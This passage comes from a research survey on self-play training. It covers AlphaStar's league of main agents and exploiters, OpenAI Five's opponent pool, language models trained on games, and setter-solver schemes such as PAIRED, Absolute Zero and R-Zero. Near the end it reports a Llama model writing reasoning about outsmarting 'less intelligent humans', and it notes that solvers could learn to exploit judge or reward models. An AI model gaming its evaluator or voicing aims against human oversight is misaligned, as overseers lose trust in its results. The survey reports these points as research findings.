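Past versions of one agent tend to share its blind spots. DeepMind therefore trained three kinds of agent side by side, all of which began by imitating human players in 971,000 recorded games. The *main agents*, one for each of the game's three races (the factions a player can choose), were meant to become strong. *Main exploiters* looked for weaknesses in the current main agents, and *league exploiters* looked for strategies that no player in the pool could beat. The twelve agents added almost 900 frozen players to the pool in 44 days.

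| Role | Opponents | A frozen copy joins the pool | Return to the imitation-trained start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents (3) | 35% current main agents; 50% PFSP over all past players; 15% PFSP over past main agents they can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiters (3) | Current main agents, or their past versions | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time |
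| League exploiters (6) | PFSP over all past players | After beating every player in the pool in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the time |

An exploiter can be useful without being a good all-round player. Even if its strategy works only because the main agent has not prepared for it, the main agent then meets that strategy in the pool and has to learn to counter it.

A main exploiter that has just returned to its starting point faces a main agent with weeks more training and could lose nearly every game, the same disengagement that stalled coevolving populations. DeepMind's rule therefore gives a weak exploiter easier opponents. If its chance of winning is below 20%, it plays past versions of the main agents, chosen by the matched weighting. Above 20%, it plays the current main agents, because Vinyals and colleagues judged that the results carry enough signal. (Their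 wording, "half of the time, and if" the chance is below 20%, leaves it unclear whether stronger exploiters also play some games against past versions.) The outcome variance is 0.16 at a 20% win rate, almost two-thirds of its maximum, and 0.02 at 2%, so the rule takes effect well before the signal disappears.

### What each part contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts separately in a smaller set-up with one map, one race and 10 billion training steps. They measured strength by Elo rating. To measure forgetting, they took the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

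| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest copy only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest copy, half PFSP | 1,540 | 71% |

The paper's rating formula uses e where Elo's uses 10, so a 400-point gap predicts a 73% win rate instead of 91%. On this scale, an agent trained with the prioritised draw should beat one trained with the equal draw 58% of the time. Training against the latest copy produced a much stronger agent than either draw, but that agent lost more often than not to some earlier version of itself. Combining latest-copy training with the prioritised draw removed this forgetting but added only 21 rating points, which predicts a 51% win rate against the agent trained on the latest copy alone. Ratings alone would therefore have given almost no reason to keep a pool of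 past players.

The exploiters made a larger difference. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824, which predicts a 67% win rate against the version without exploiters. A measure of how well the population performs when it fields its best mixture of players rose from 6% to 35% and then 62%. Training each exploiter takes extra compute, and the ablations do not show what that compute would have achieved if DeepMind had used it on the main agents. DeepMind also compared the prioritised draw only with the equal one, not the hard weighting with the matched one.

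Good opponents were not enough by themselves. Without any human data, the agent reached a rating of 149, far below the 418 of the game's "very easy" built-in opponent. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft and uses them badly, and trying actions at random will almost never produce the thousands of correct steps needed to use aircraft well. An equally strong opponent doesn't help, because it hasn't found those steps either.

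Noise in the results also mattered. During training, but not in real matches, AlphaStar's value function had access to what the opponent was doing, which helped separate bad decisions from bad luck with hidden information. In a test against fixed opponents, agents trained with this help won 82% of their games, compared with 22% for agents trained without it.

### Simulated wrestlers and Dota 2

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) had already tested a simpler pool in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*. They trained simulated bodies to play games such as sumo, in which a player wins by knocking the other down or pushing it out of the ring. They drew each opponent at random from a window of past versions, varied the width of the window, and played the resulting agents against each other at many points in training.

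Agents that trained only against the latest version did worst. With a humanoid body they won 25% of their games on average, compared with 35% for agents whose opponents came from the whole history and 63% for those whose opponents came from its newer half. With a four-legged "ant" body, the whole history worked best, giving a 50% win rate compared with 34% for the latest version only. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the weakest opponents explain the difference between the two bodies. An untrained humanoid can't stand up and loses within a few steps, so games against it carry almost no learning signal, while an untrained ant on a small arena is still hard to move. How far back a pool should reach therefore seems to depend on how quickly old versions become useless as opponents.

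In games where each side had its own network, Bansal and colleagues also found that when the networks trained against the latest opponent, one side pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Training against randomly chosen older opponents was more stable.

OpenAI Five, a program for the team game Dota 2, used a pool that adjusted itself. As *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains, it played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against past ones, to keep it from forgetting how to beat a wide range of opponents. Each past version i had a quality score qᵢ, and the program drew it with a probability pᵢ proportional to e^qᵢ. A new version entered with the highest score in the pool. When the learner beat version i, the score changed to

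qᵢ − 0.01/(N pᵢ)

where N is the number of past versions. When the learner lost, the score stayed the same. Dividing by pᵢ corrects for how often each version plays. Version i comes up in a fraction pᵢ of these games and loses a fraction x of them, so its score falls by an average of 0.01x/N per game, however often the program draws it. A version that the learner always beats thus fades ten times as fast as one that it beats a tenth of the time. Like AlphaStar's hard weighting, the rule favours opponents that still win, and it has no special preference for an even match.

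### Exploiters that learn too slowly

DeepMind had enough compute to let exploiters work their way up, running 16,000 matches at once for each of its twelve learners. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes another team's attempt to rebuild the league with far less compute. Giving each exploiter DeepMind's number of training steps would have taken more than ten days per round. With fewer steps, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent, and the problem grew as training went on.

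Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, found a way to give exploiters feedback on every action. An exploiter trains against a frozen main agent, and the main agent's network already contains an estimate, Q, of how well the main agent will do after each action it could take next. Since one side's gain is the other's loss, a position that looks bad to the main agent should be good for the exploiter. The exploiter's reward for an action becomes

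game reward − α × γ × (highest Q in the main agent's next position)

where γ, just below 1, discounts later rewards and α sets the weight of the extra term. Bairamian and colleagues also subtract a constant so that the extra term never exceeds zero. Otherwise an exploiter could collect reward by staying in good positions and never finishing the game.

The main agent's value estimates add information that the exploiter's own value function lacks, because they come from a network that has already played many more games. But they are unreliable in the positions that the main agent misjudges, which are the ones an exploiter should look for. If the main agent wrongly estimates that it is winning, the extra term penalises the exploiter for a good discovery. In Connect 4, a small weight on the opponent's estimate sped up learning, but exploiters that learned from that estimate alone failed completely.

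The main test used Ubisoft's sword-fighting game For Honor, with α = 0.01. An exploiter finished when it won 85% of its duels against the current main agent, and the next one then started against an improved main agent. With the Minimax reward, 11 exploiters in a row finished within 24 hours in each of three runs. With hand-made rewards for landing or avoiding hits, 9 finished in the best runs, and fewer finished when they learned only from wins and losses. Over 100 hours, 16 exploiters finished with the Minimax reward and 13 with only win-or-lose rewards. The main agent from the best Minimax run then won 80% of 1,000 duels against the best one from the win-or-lose runs, and 66% and 70% against the two from the runs with hand-made rewards. In a boxing game, a simple reward for each punch that landed worked better than the Minimax reward, so the method is most useful where nobody knows which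 actions deserve a reward.

### Whether a pool is necessary

Later work has weakened the case that only a pool can prevent cycles. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) did over 7,000 training runs on five games with hidden information, such as versions of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's moves. They computed each trained agent's exact *exploitability*, which is how much a perfect adversary would win against it. Methods built on fictitious play and its relatives did not outperform carefully tuned, ordinary policy-gradient self-play.

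The tuning included a stronger than usual bonus for keeping the agent's choices random. The disc game shows why this can help. If each step also includes a small pull towards the centre, and the steps are small enough, play spirals inward instead of circling. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that earlier comparisons used poor settings for plain self-play because researchers expected it to fail. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports another case in which policy-gradient self-play scaled to a large real-time strategy game.

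This agrees with part of the AlphaStar evidence, where playing all past versions equally did much worse than playing the latest copy. It does not test AlphaStar's full method, which gives the latest copies a large share of the games and adds exploiters. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) also found that, in a card game, training against the latest copy worked slightly better than sampling old versions, with win rates of 64.8% and 61.6% in one test. Its explanation is that old versions use up limited training time by making mistakes the learner already knows how to punish.

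The evidence for pools is stronger in fighting games. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a thesis, a league like AlphaStar's clearly beat learners that trained without a pool, but all methods shared the same settings for the underlying algorithm, a kind of comparison that Rudolph and colleagues distrust. In *FootsiesGym*, McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026) compared four methods on a simple fighting game and trained a dedicated adversary against the agents each method produced. The agents trained with a prioritised pool came out ahead of all the others in direct matches, but they were not significantly harder to exploit than those from two forms of plain self-play. McDonald and colleagues tuned all four methods only lightly.

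The evidence on how hard the opponents should be is weaker. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) tried four selection rules for language models that compete on maths problems. Always choosing the hardest opponents gave the lowest score, 0.861, against 0.865 to 0.878 for the other rules. The gaps are small and the runs had different lengths, so this only weakly supports avoiding very strong opponents.

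### Variety as well as strength

A pool of past players can give a learner even matches and show it different ways of playing. It can provide the first without the second, since a hundred near-identical players would offer many even games but few new situations. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore count two players as different only if their results differ. Adding a second scissors player to a pool of rock, paper and scissors doesn't make the pool more diverse, and neither does adding an agent that only loses in a new way.

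AlphaStar's exploiters added variety to the pool of opponents. Vinyals and colleagues searched the games between players of one race for loops in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each at least 70% of the time. They found about 3 million loops that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among the main agents alone. The main agents mostly improved without forming such loops, while the rest of the pool contained many specialists.

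Other projects have added variety using fewer resources. The drone-racing agent in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raced against its own past versions 75% of the time. In the other races it faced a fixed set of 20 other policies, four of which had learned only to fly fast laps and did not react to opponents. In a simulated badminton game, *ShuttleArena* (2026) found that a wider range of past opponents delayed the point at which self-play seemed to stop improving, although individual runs varied considerably.

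The setting can matter as much as the opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) presents a method that chooses the opponent and the setting together by estimating the learner's *regret*, the gap between its result and the best result it could have had. Unlike x(1 − x), regret is zero in a game of pure chance. In a laser-tag game and a car-racing game, the opponent and the map that each had the highest average regret did not form the pair with the highest regret. A trainer who picks the opponent first and the map afterwards can therefore miss the match the learner would learn most from.

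## Language models playing games against themselves and against fixed opponents

Researchers who train language models on small games usually hope that a model that learns to reason through a hand of poker will also reason better about mathematics, whereas AlphaStar's trainers wanted a program that wins at StarCraft II. As in StarCraft II, the rules decide every game correctly, so the model cannot win by fooling a judge, but it can get better at the games without getting better at anything else.

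### One model on both sides of three games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on three two-player text games. The first is tic-tac-toe. The second is Kuhn poker, a three-card form of poker in which each player holds one card and chooses whether to bet, call or fold. The third is a negotiation game in which the players trade goods, such as wheat and wood, that they value differently. The same model plays both sides, and its instructions specify which player it is. On each turn it writes out its reasoning and then a move. The model receives a reward only at the end of the game, which is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

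Liu and colleagues trained the models on games, without any maths problems, then tested them on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two in science and general knowledge. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model without instruction training, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, and varied by about half a point over three runs. The standard method, training the same model on maths problems with known answers, gave a slightly higher score of 46.0%.

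Self-play accounts for only part of this gain. Training the model to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model raised its average to 39.7%, achieving more than half of the self-play improvement. Models that had already received more training gained less from self-play. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 23.9% to 25.9%, and a model already trained to reason on DeepSeek's output rose from 60.4% to 61.8%. Some of the base model's gain therefore probably comes from learning to write out an orderly solution, which other kinds of training also teach.

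### A baseline for each game and role

The two players in a game often have unequal chances. The first player has an advantage in tic-tac-toe, and the players in Kuhn poker act on different information. A single baseline for both roles can't correct for this, because the results of a zero-sum game always average to zero over the two roles, and subtracting zero leaves the updates as noisy as before.

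Suppose the first player wins 90% of games and there are no draws. Its average result is +0.8, and the second player's is −0.8. With separate baselines, a win has an advantage of +0.2 for the first player and +1.8 for the second. The average squared advantage is 0.36, compared with 1 for the shared baseline.

SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average b of the results R for each game and role:

b ← 0.95b + 0.05R, advantage = R − b

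When Liu and colleagues removed these baselines, the model's output shrank within about 200 steps from about 2,000 characters of reasoning per turn to little more than the move itself. Its accuracy in maths fell from 35% to 12%. With the baselines, the reasoning stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters.

Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to noisy updates, but the size of the effect is surprising because separate baselines reduce the average squared advantage by only 6%, even when the first player wins 62% of self-play games. The first player's share of wins rose to that level from 43% during training. These shares combine all three games, however, so the imbalances within each game may be larger.

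Later work keeps the separation by role. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, compare each attempt only with others in the same role, and also give each turn its own advantage. A running average becomes a problem when there are many games. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, had a language model write 26 new games and expanded the collection to 336 variants, most of which came up only a few times in training. With SPIRAL's baselines, scores peaked early, typically within 40 steps, and then stayed well below their starting point for most of the run. Li and colleagues replaced the running average with

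b = (K × average of the other results + κ × prediction) / (K + κ)

Here K is the number of other games in the same batch with the same rules and role. The prediction comes from a simple model fitted to earlier results from all the variants, and its weight, κ, is set to 4. With five plays of each variant, K is also 4, so the two parts count equally. The method also subtracts a rough estimate of how good the current position is. On four language models, it scored 0.5 to 2.2 points higher than SPIRAL's baselines.

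### Random, fixed and improving opponents

Liu and colleagues also varied the opponent. Training against an opponent that moved at random led to collapse, although the learner won more often than it lost. Training against two fixed language models, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, helped at first, but then progress levelled off. Based on win rates from training, they conclude that the learner had learned to exploit the habits of an opponent that never changed, whereas self-play kept getting harder.

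| Training step | Win rate against the fixed Gemini opponent | Outcome variance | Win rate in self-play, against the copy from 16 steps earlier | Outcome variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 0 | 52.3% | 0.249 |
| 128 | 37.5% | 0.234 | 51.7% | 0.250 |
| 384 | 62.5% | 0.234 | 50.9% | 0.250 |

The benchmark scores differ far more than the later win rates. Models trained only on Kuhn poker averaged 43.4% after self-play, 33.4% after training against Gemini and 29.6% after training against Mistral. The untrained model scored 34.0%, so training against neither fixed opponent improved the average score.

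Lopsided results alone can't explain this difference. At win rates of 37.5% and 62.5%, the outcome variance is 94% of its maximum. Self-play was also uneven between roles. By the end of the three-game run, the first player won 62.4% of games, which gives almost the same variance as the late games against Gemini. The learner may have lost time at the start, when it won no games against Gemini. But the win rates against Gemini are all multiples of one-eighth, which suggests that each comes from only 8 or 16 games. A model with a true win rate of 15% would lose 16 games in a row about 7% of the time, so the learner's true win rate at the start may not have been zero.

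Self-play win rates stay near 50% whether or not training works, even when the opponent is a copy from 16 steps earlier, because the two models are nearly the same. A steady 52% win rate against that copy would mean a gain of about 14 Elo points every 16 steps, or roughly 350 points over the whole run if skill were a single number. Telling 52% from 50% with confidence takes about 2,500 games.

A rising win rate against a fixed opponent is also ambiguous. The model trained by self-play on all three games improved against Gemini-2.0-Flash, a close relative of the fixed training opponent, winning 12.5% of games before training, 28.5% at step 128 and 66.7% at step 384. In Kuhn poker alone, its win rate rose from 37.5% at step 128 to 68.8% at step 384, almost the same rise as in the run against the fixed Gemini opponent. Liu and colleagues read the rise as exploitation in the fixed-opponent run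 and as progress in the self-play run, and only the benchmark scores justify that distinction.

Even those scores don't establish that the learner exploited Gemini's habits. A model that had specialized in Gemini's weaknesses should beat Gemini more often than a generalist does. The scores show no sign of this, although the samples are small and the two Gemini versions differ. The results fit a less specific explanation, that the model learned little that was useful elsewhere from playing one unchanging opponent.

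A trainer can also use several fixed opponents of increasing strength. In *Elo-Evolve* (2026), three language models start with Elo ratings of 1,400, 1,700 and 2,000, and the ratings determine how often the learner meets each one. Since these opponents never change, the trainers generate their answers once and store them, which greatly reduces the computation needed for training. When models compete on maths problems, having opponents seems to matter more than the rule for choosing them. In *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games*, training with any of the four rules beat training a single model alone, by 0.4 to 2.1 percentage points.

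### Even results from a narrow range of play

Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, compared training against opponents of different strengths. Their 7-billion-parameter model played six games, including Connect Four and Nim, against opponents ranging from a random player to a search program that simulated up to 1,000 continuations per move. It won 56.6% of games against the random player, about half against itself, 35.2% against the weakest search program and 5.4% against the strongest. They then trained a separate copy of the model on the games against each opponent, and the copy trained on self-play did best against four test opponents.

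Outcome variance again explains only part of this, since it was nearly the same against the random player (0.246) as in self-play (0.25), yet self-play taught more. Zhang and colleagues point to the variety of moves, which was greatest in self-play, because a clear gap in skill lets the stronger side win repeatedly with the same few strategies. To test whether the amount of data was the problem, they duplicated data from games against the weakest search program until there was as much as from self-play. The copies added no new situations, and the trained model got worse, even more so when they also matched the proportions of good and bad moves.

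Their method also makes it harder to learn from strong opponents. It scores each move by the share of games the model went on to win, and counts the move as good only if that share is above 50%. Against an opponent that wins 95% of the time, hardly any move passes, and even the best one available usually fails. Setting the threshold to the model's actual win rate against that opponent would avoid this, for the same reason that unequal roles need separate baselines.

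Training that improves a model's play doesn't necessarily improve its other abilities. Self-play raised the model's average win rate against the four test opponents from 32% to 50%, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose only from 70.5% to 70.7%.

Training against a strong fixed opponent did work in one case. *GIFT* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to play tic-tac-toe against either Gemini-2.5-Flash or Qwen3-14B, which won 66% of its games against Gemini. The small model won 1% of its games against Gemini before training, 46% after training against Gemini, and 75% after training against Qwen. The results probably stayed varied enough to learn from because a draw earned half a point and the trainers kept only the quarter of attempts with the most varied results in each round.

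The learner that trained against Qwen also improved more on general benchmarks. Its average score rose from 27.1% to 35.0%, compared with 29.6% after training against Gemini. Training against a fixed opponent can therefore produce gains outside the game, at least in a small model with low initial scores. In a social deduction game, the choice of opponent made little difference.

Practising against the test opponent is apparently not the best way to learn to beat it. In the card-game experiments in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, a learner trained only against a fixed, hand-written strategy later won 29.9% of its games against that strategy, while a learner trained by self-play won 32.5%.

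Self-play can also train an agent too narrowly. *PillagerBench* (2025) tests teams of language-model agents against each other in Minecraft games, and one agent played 20 rounds against an identical copy of itself. In a game where the opponent's strategy matters little, the agent's average result against the built-in opponents improved from 8 points behind to 1.8 behind after 15 rounds. In a game where the opponent's strategy matters a great deal, its average fell from 3 points ahead to 5.2 behind after 20 rounds. The agent had adapted to its own style of play, even though its opponent was exactly as strong as it was throughout.

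### Rewarding reasoning as well as results

If winning doesn't show whether a model has learned anything general, a trainer could reward general reasoning directly. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, argue that a win gives the same reward to a rule of thumb such as "King beats Queen" as to working through the cases and comparing expected payoffs, although only the latter is useful elsewhere. They change SPIRAL's advantage to

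new advantage = game advantage × φ + 0.2 × ψ

GPT-4 reads a sample of the games and assigns both scores. φ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract and well structured the reasoning is. ψ runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens, adapts and stays coherent from turn to turn.

The φ term sets how much each game counts. If the model loses, its game advantage is negative, so abstract reasoning receives the full penalty and a rule of thumb receives almost none. Abstract reasoning therefore gains from φ only if it also wins more often. The ψ term rewards a quality of the reasoning regardless of the result. When Feng and colleagues removed ψ, scores fell on eight of nine benchmarks.

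The full STRATAGEM method beat the paper's own re-run of SPIRAL on eight of nine benchmarks, but the re-run was weak. On one set of 40 competition problems, the re-run scored 45%, below the untrained model's 50%, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42% to 62%. On the eight benchmarks that both papers used, STRATAGEM averages 43.3%, below the 44.5% that Liu and colleagues reported for SPIRAL. This makes STRATAGEM's improvement over SPIRAL uncertain, but it doesn't show that STRATAGEM is worse, because the tests differ in detail.

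Rewarding good reasoning also means relying on a judge again, and the model could learn to produce whatever that judge scores highly. Feng and colleagues had two other language models re-score about 200 games and found substantial agreement with GPT-4. The agreement makes it less likely that the scores reflect a quirk of GPT-4, but all three models could share a bias toward abstract-sounding text.

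Li and colleagues tested more directly what carries over from games. Before any self-play, they had models imitate a larger model, Qwen3-32B, under several conditions that each used the same amount of text. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B-Base on 13 benchmarks.

| What the model imitated | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 45.5% |
| Play in the new games, with the reasoning removed | 28.8% |
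| Play in SPIRAL's three games | 60.6% |
| Solutions to maths and logic problems, no games | 60.8% |
| Play in the new games | 62.5% |

The written reasoning mattered far more than whether it came from a game. Self-play with the improved baselines then added 2.4 points, for a total of 64.9%. Increasing the number of game families from 4 to 23, with the number of example games held constant, raised the average from 59.1% to 63.5%. The advantage of games over ordinary problems did not hold for every model. For Mistral-Nemo, the maths and logic problems worked better than the new games by 5.8 points.

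Competition may not be essential either. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, which could already reason at length, on a small version of Hanabi, a card game in which all players share one score. The model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 60.7% to 62.1%, compared with 61.4% after training on Kuhn poker and 63.5% after tic-tac-toe. The differences are small, and the cooperative game helped about as much as the competitive ones.

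## Problem-setters and solvers: training one model to set tasks of the right difficulty

A game supplies its own problems, because every move by the opponent creates a new position to deal with. In mathematics and programming, someone has to write the problems, and good ones at the right level are scarce. Several research groups have therefore made problem-writing a role in self-play. A *setter* proposes a task, a *solver* attempts it, and both learn from the result. They may be two models or one model under two sets of instructions. (Papers also call the setter a proposer, a challenger or a teacher. The proposer in a debate has a different job, which is to offer answers.)

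Because the roles are unequal, how hard the tasks become depends on what earns the setter a reward.

### Rewarding the setter for failure

Suppose the setter's reward is 1 − p, where p is the solver's *solve rate*, the fraction of its attempts that succeed. One side's gain is then the other's loss, as in chess, but unlike a chess player, who is limited to legal moves, the setter can propose a task that nobody could do. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with mazes, where a setter trained only to lower the solver's reward learns to wall off the goal.

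Every sealed maze then earns the setter the same full reward and the solver nothing. Cartlidge and Bullock countered this kind of disengagement in coevolving populations by reducing the parasites' virulence. Placing the walls at random doesn't help much, because random walls rarely form corridors and the difficulty doesn't rise as the solver improves.

### A setter that does the task itself

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, made the setter carry out each task before the solver tried it. The setter, which they call Alice, acts in a simulated world until it chooses to stop. The solver, Bob, must then undo what Alice did or, after a reset, repeat it. Because Alice has just done the task, Bob can do it too, provided that actions in that world are reversible or that the world can go back to its starting state. If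 Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, the rewards are

Bob: −γ t_B

Alice: γ × max(0, t_B − t_A)

where γ only sets the scale. If Bob fails, t_B counts as the episode's step limit minus t_A.

Suppose the limit is 100 steps. If Alice takes 10 steps and Bob fails, t_B is 90 and Alice earns 80γ. If Alice takes 40 steps and Bob fails, Alice earns only 20γ. If Alice takes 10 steps and Bob succeeds in 12, Alice earns 2γ. So the most rewarding tasks are the shortest ones that Bob can't yet do, and these are probably just beyond its ability.

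Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that in a simple, predictable world the game reaches equilibrium only when Bob knows the shortest route between any two states. If Alice were earning a reward on some task, Bob would be slower than her and could improve. If Bob were slow on a task that Alice never set, she could earn a reward by setting it and taking the shortest route. The argument doesn't show that training reaches this equilibrium.

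One test used a corridor with 25 positions, where Bob had to walk from one random position to another. A setter that moved at random helped Bob at first but later held it back, because it never set long walks. The trained setter began with short walks and set longer ones as Bob improved. With it, Bob eventually did as well as with a standard method that gives a bonus for visiting rarely seen positions. In a maze with a key, a door and a light switch, practice with Alice greatly reduced the number of attempts Bob needed to learn a separate task, although this count leaves out the practice episodes.

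### Rewarding regret

Alice can only set tasks that it can do itself, in a world that already exists. Dennis and colleagues wanted a setter that builds new worlds, so they added a second solver. In their method, PAIRED, the *protagonist* is the agent that the trainer wants to improve, and the *antagonist* is on the setter's side. Both attempt each maze, and the setter's reward is the protagonist's regret:

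regret = antagonist's reward − protagonist's reward

The regret is zero in a sealed maze, where both solvers get nothing, and in a maze that both solve. The setter is rewarded only for mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't, so it has to find harder ones as the protagonist learns. To reduce noise, the trainers give both solvers several attempts and subtract the protagonist's average reward from the antagonist's best.

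Dennis and colleagues prove that a learner that minimises its worst-case regret will succeed at every task where success is possible. The proof assumes that a single policy can do this, and that the rewards for success and failure are clearly separate. In unfamiliar mazes, agents trained with PAIRED did better than agents trained on random mazes or against a setter that was rewarded when they failed.

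Regret rules out impossible tasks, but it doesn't measure how much the solver can learn. A maze that the antagonist always solves and the protagonist never solves has maximum regret but zero outcome variance. The main check on this is probably that both solvers learn from the same mazes, which keeps the gap between them small. If the gap disappears, the setter gets no guidance.

### Two formulas for language models

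Language models can write their own tasks, and two systems from 2025 reward them for doing so without a second solver. Both estimate p by having the solver attempt each task several times. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use the reward

0 if p = 0 or p = 1, otherwise 1 − p

while Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use

1 − 2 × |p − ½|

and subtract a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The table leaves out this penalty.

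| Solve rate p | Reward for failure, 1 − p | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Outcome variance, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Absolute Zero reward equals PAIRED's estimate of regret when one solver fills both roles, which is the solver's best score minus its average score. Zhao and colleagues write that moderately difficult tasks earn the most, but their formula gives the highest reward to the hardest task that the solver solves at least once. With eight attempts, a task solved once earns the maximum, 0.875.

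Chance weakens the incentive to set very hard tasks, because such a task often yields no success and then gets no reward. With n attempts, a task with true solve rate p gets an average reward of (1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ, which peaks at a solve rate of about 26% for eight attempts and about 11% for 32. Measuring difficulty with more attempts therefore pushes the setter towards harder tasks.

R-Zero's reward peaks when the solver's success rate, p, is 50%. Huang and colleagues justify this with a result that the solver's distance from the best possible policy is at least proportional to p(1 − p). Like the bound on one training step, this result doesn't show that the solver learns most at 50%.

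R-Zero also uses a different p. It has no answer key, so the solver answers each question ten times, the most common answer becomes the label, and p is the share of answers that match it. This share can't be zero, and a share of 50% doesn't mean half the answers are right. A question with two readings could split the solver's answers evenly and earn the full reward.

### What the two systems achieved

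In Absolute Zero, one model writes short Python programs and then solves puzzles about them. It predicts a program's output, finds an input that produces a given output, or writes a program to fit examples. The trainers use Python to check the answers and to discard programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different outputs on two runs.

A 7-billion-parameter code model's average score on code and maths benchmarks rose from 40.2% to 50.4%, 1.8 points above the best of the comparison models, which had trained on problems that people collected. Its maths score rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although it had practised only on code. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from ordinary training on curated maths problems. The Llama model occasionally wrote worrying passages in its reasoning, such as one about outsmarting machines and "less intelligent humans", which Zhao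 and colleagues take as a sign that such systems still need oversight.

The setter's reward contributed only a small part of the gain. With a general 7-billion-parameter model, the full method raised the average from 39.8% to 46.8%. When the trainers only prompted the setter, without training it on its reward, the average was 45.4%, so four-fifths of the gain remained. The average fell further, to 43.8%, when they stopped showing the setter past tasks and telling it to write something different. Variety in the tasks seems to have mattered more than fine control of their difficulty.

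R-Zero trains two separate copies of a model, one to set maths questions and the other to solve them. Over three rounds, the score of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Base on seven maths benchmarks rose from 42.6% to 49.9%, compared with 45.0% when the setter was untrained. (A second table in the paper puts the final score at 49.1%.) Training the setter accounted for about two-thirds of the gain in this model and about a third in the 8-billion-parameter version.

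Huang and colleagues also filter the questions, training the solver only on those where between three and seven of the ten answers agree. Without this filter, the smaller model averaged 26.7% on general reasoning tests, compared with 26.3% for the untrained model and 31.2% for the full method.

### When the majority is wrong

R-Zero's labels became less accurate as its questions got harder. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions after each round and compared the majority answers, which served as labels, with GPT-4o's answers, which they treated as correct. The share of correct labels fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. In a separate check with Gemini as the reference, the share fell from 71% to 42% over four rounds. The solver's maths score rose for three rounds and then dropped from 49.1% to 46.5%.

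The method itself causes some decline in label accuracy, because it rewards the setter most for questions that split the solver's answers, and the majority vote is least reliable on those questions. But wrong labels don't fully explain the drop in scores. The 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when 49% of its labels were correct, while a 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline when 71% were correct.

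The J measure that Rad and colleagues introduced helps explain how a model can learn from labels that are mostly wrong. Suppose 49% of the labels are right and half the answers match the label on every question. Right answers then still earn the reward more often than wrong ones, unless nearly all the answers that disagree with a wrong label are correct. The same probably holds when 42% of the labels are right, yet the scores fell. Huang and colleagues suspect they also fell because a model trained only on its own output loses variety and amplifies its own biases. When one model both set and solved the problems, its score peaked after the first round, and only 33% of its labels were right by the third.

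A program can't check the answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a letter, and there is no single answer to vote on. Meta's *Language Self-Play* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) handles these requests by having a reward model score the solver's answers. The setter gets a higher reward when the scores are lower. Because this again rewards the setter for the solver's failure, the method adds a penalty for moving far from the original model, which should keep the setter from producing nonsense. The method improved a 3-billion-parameter model at following instructions without any training data. But the reward model acts as a judge, and the solver could learn to exploit its errors.

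### Choosing from existing tasks

A trainer who already has many tasks can select them by difficulty without a setter. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, studied common formulas for estimating regret without a second solver. These estimates tracked the agent's success rate, not its true regret, so much of the training went to tasks that the agent had already mastered. Their alternative draws many random tasks, lets the agent attempt each one several times, and trains mostly on those with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on the task. They call this quantity *learnability*, a word that Zhao and colleagues use for their own formula. The method beat the regret-based methods in mazes and simulated robot navigation.

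The two criteria differ most on hard tasks, because regret measures how much the agent has left to learn, while learnability measures how much it can learn from its current attempts. A solvable task with a 10% solve rate has a regret of 0.9, close to the maximum, but a learnability of only 0.09. A solvable task that the agent never completes has a regret of 1 and a learnability of 0.

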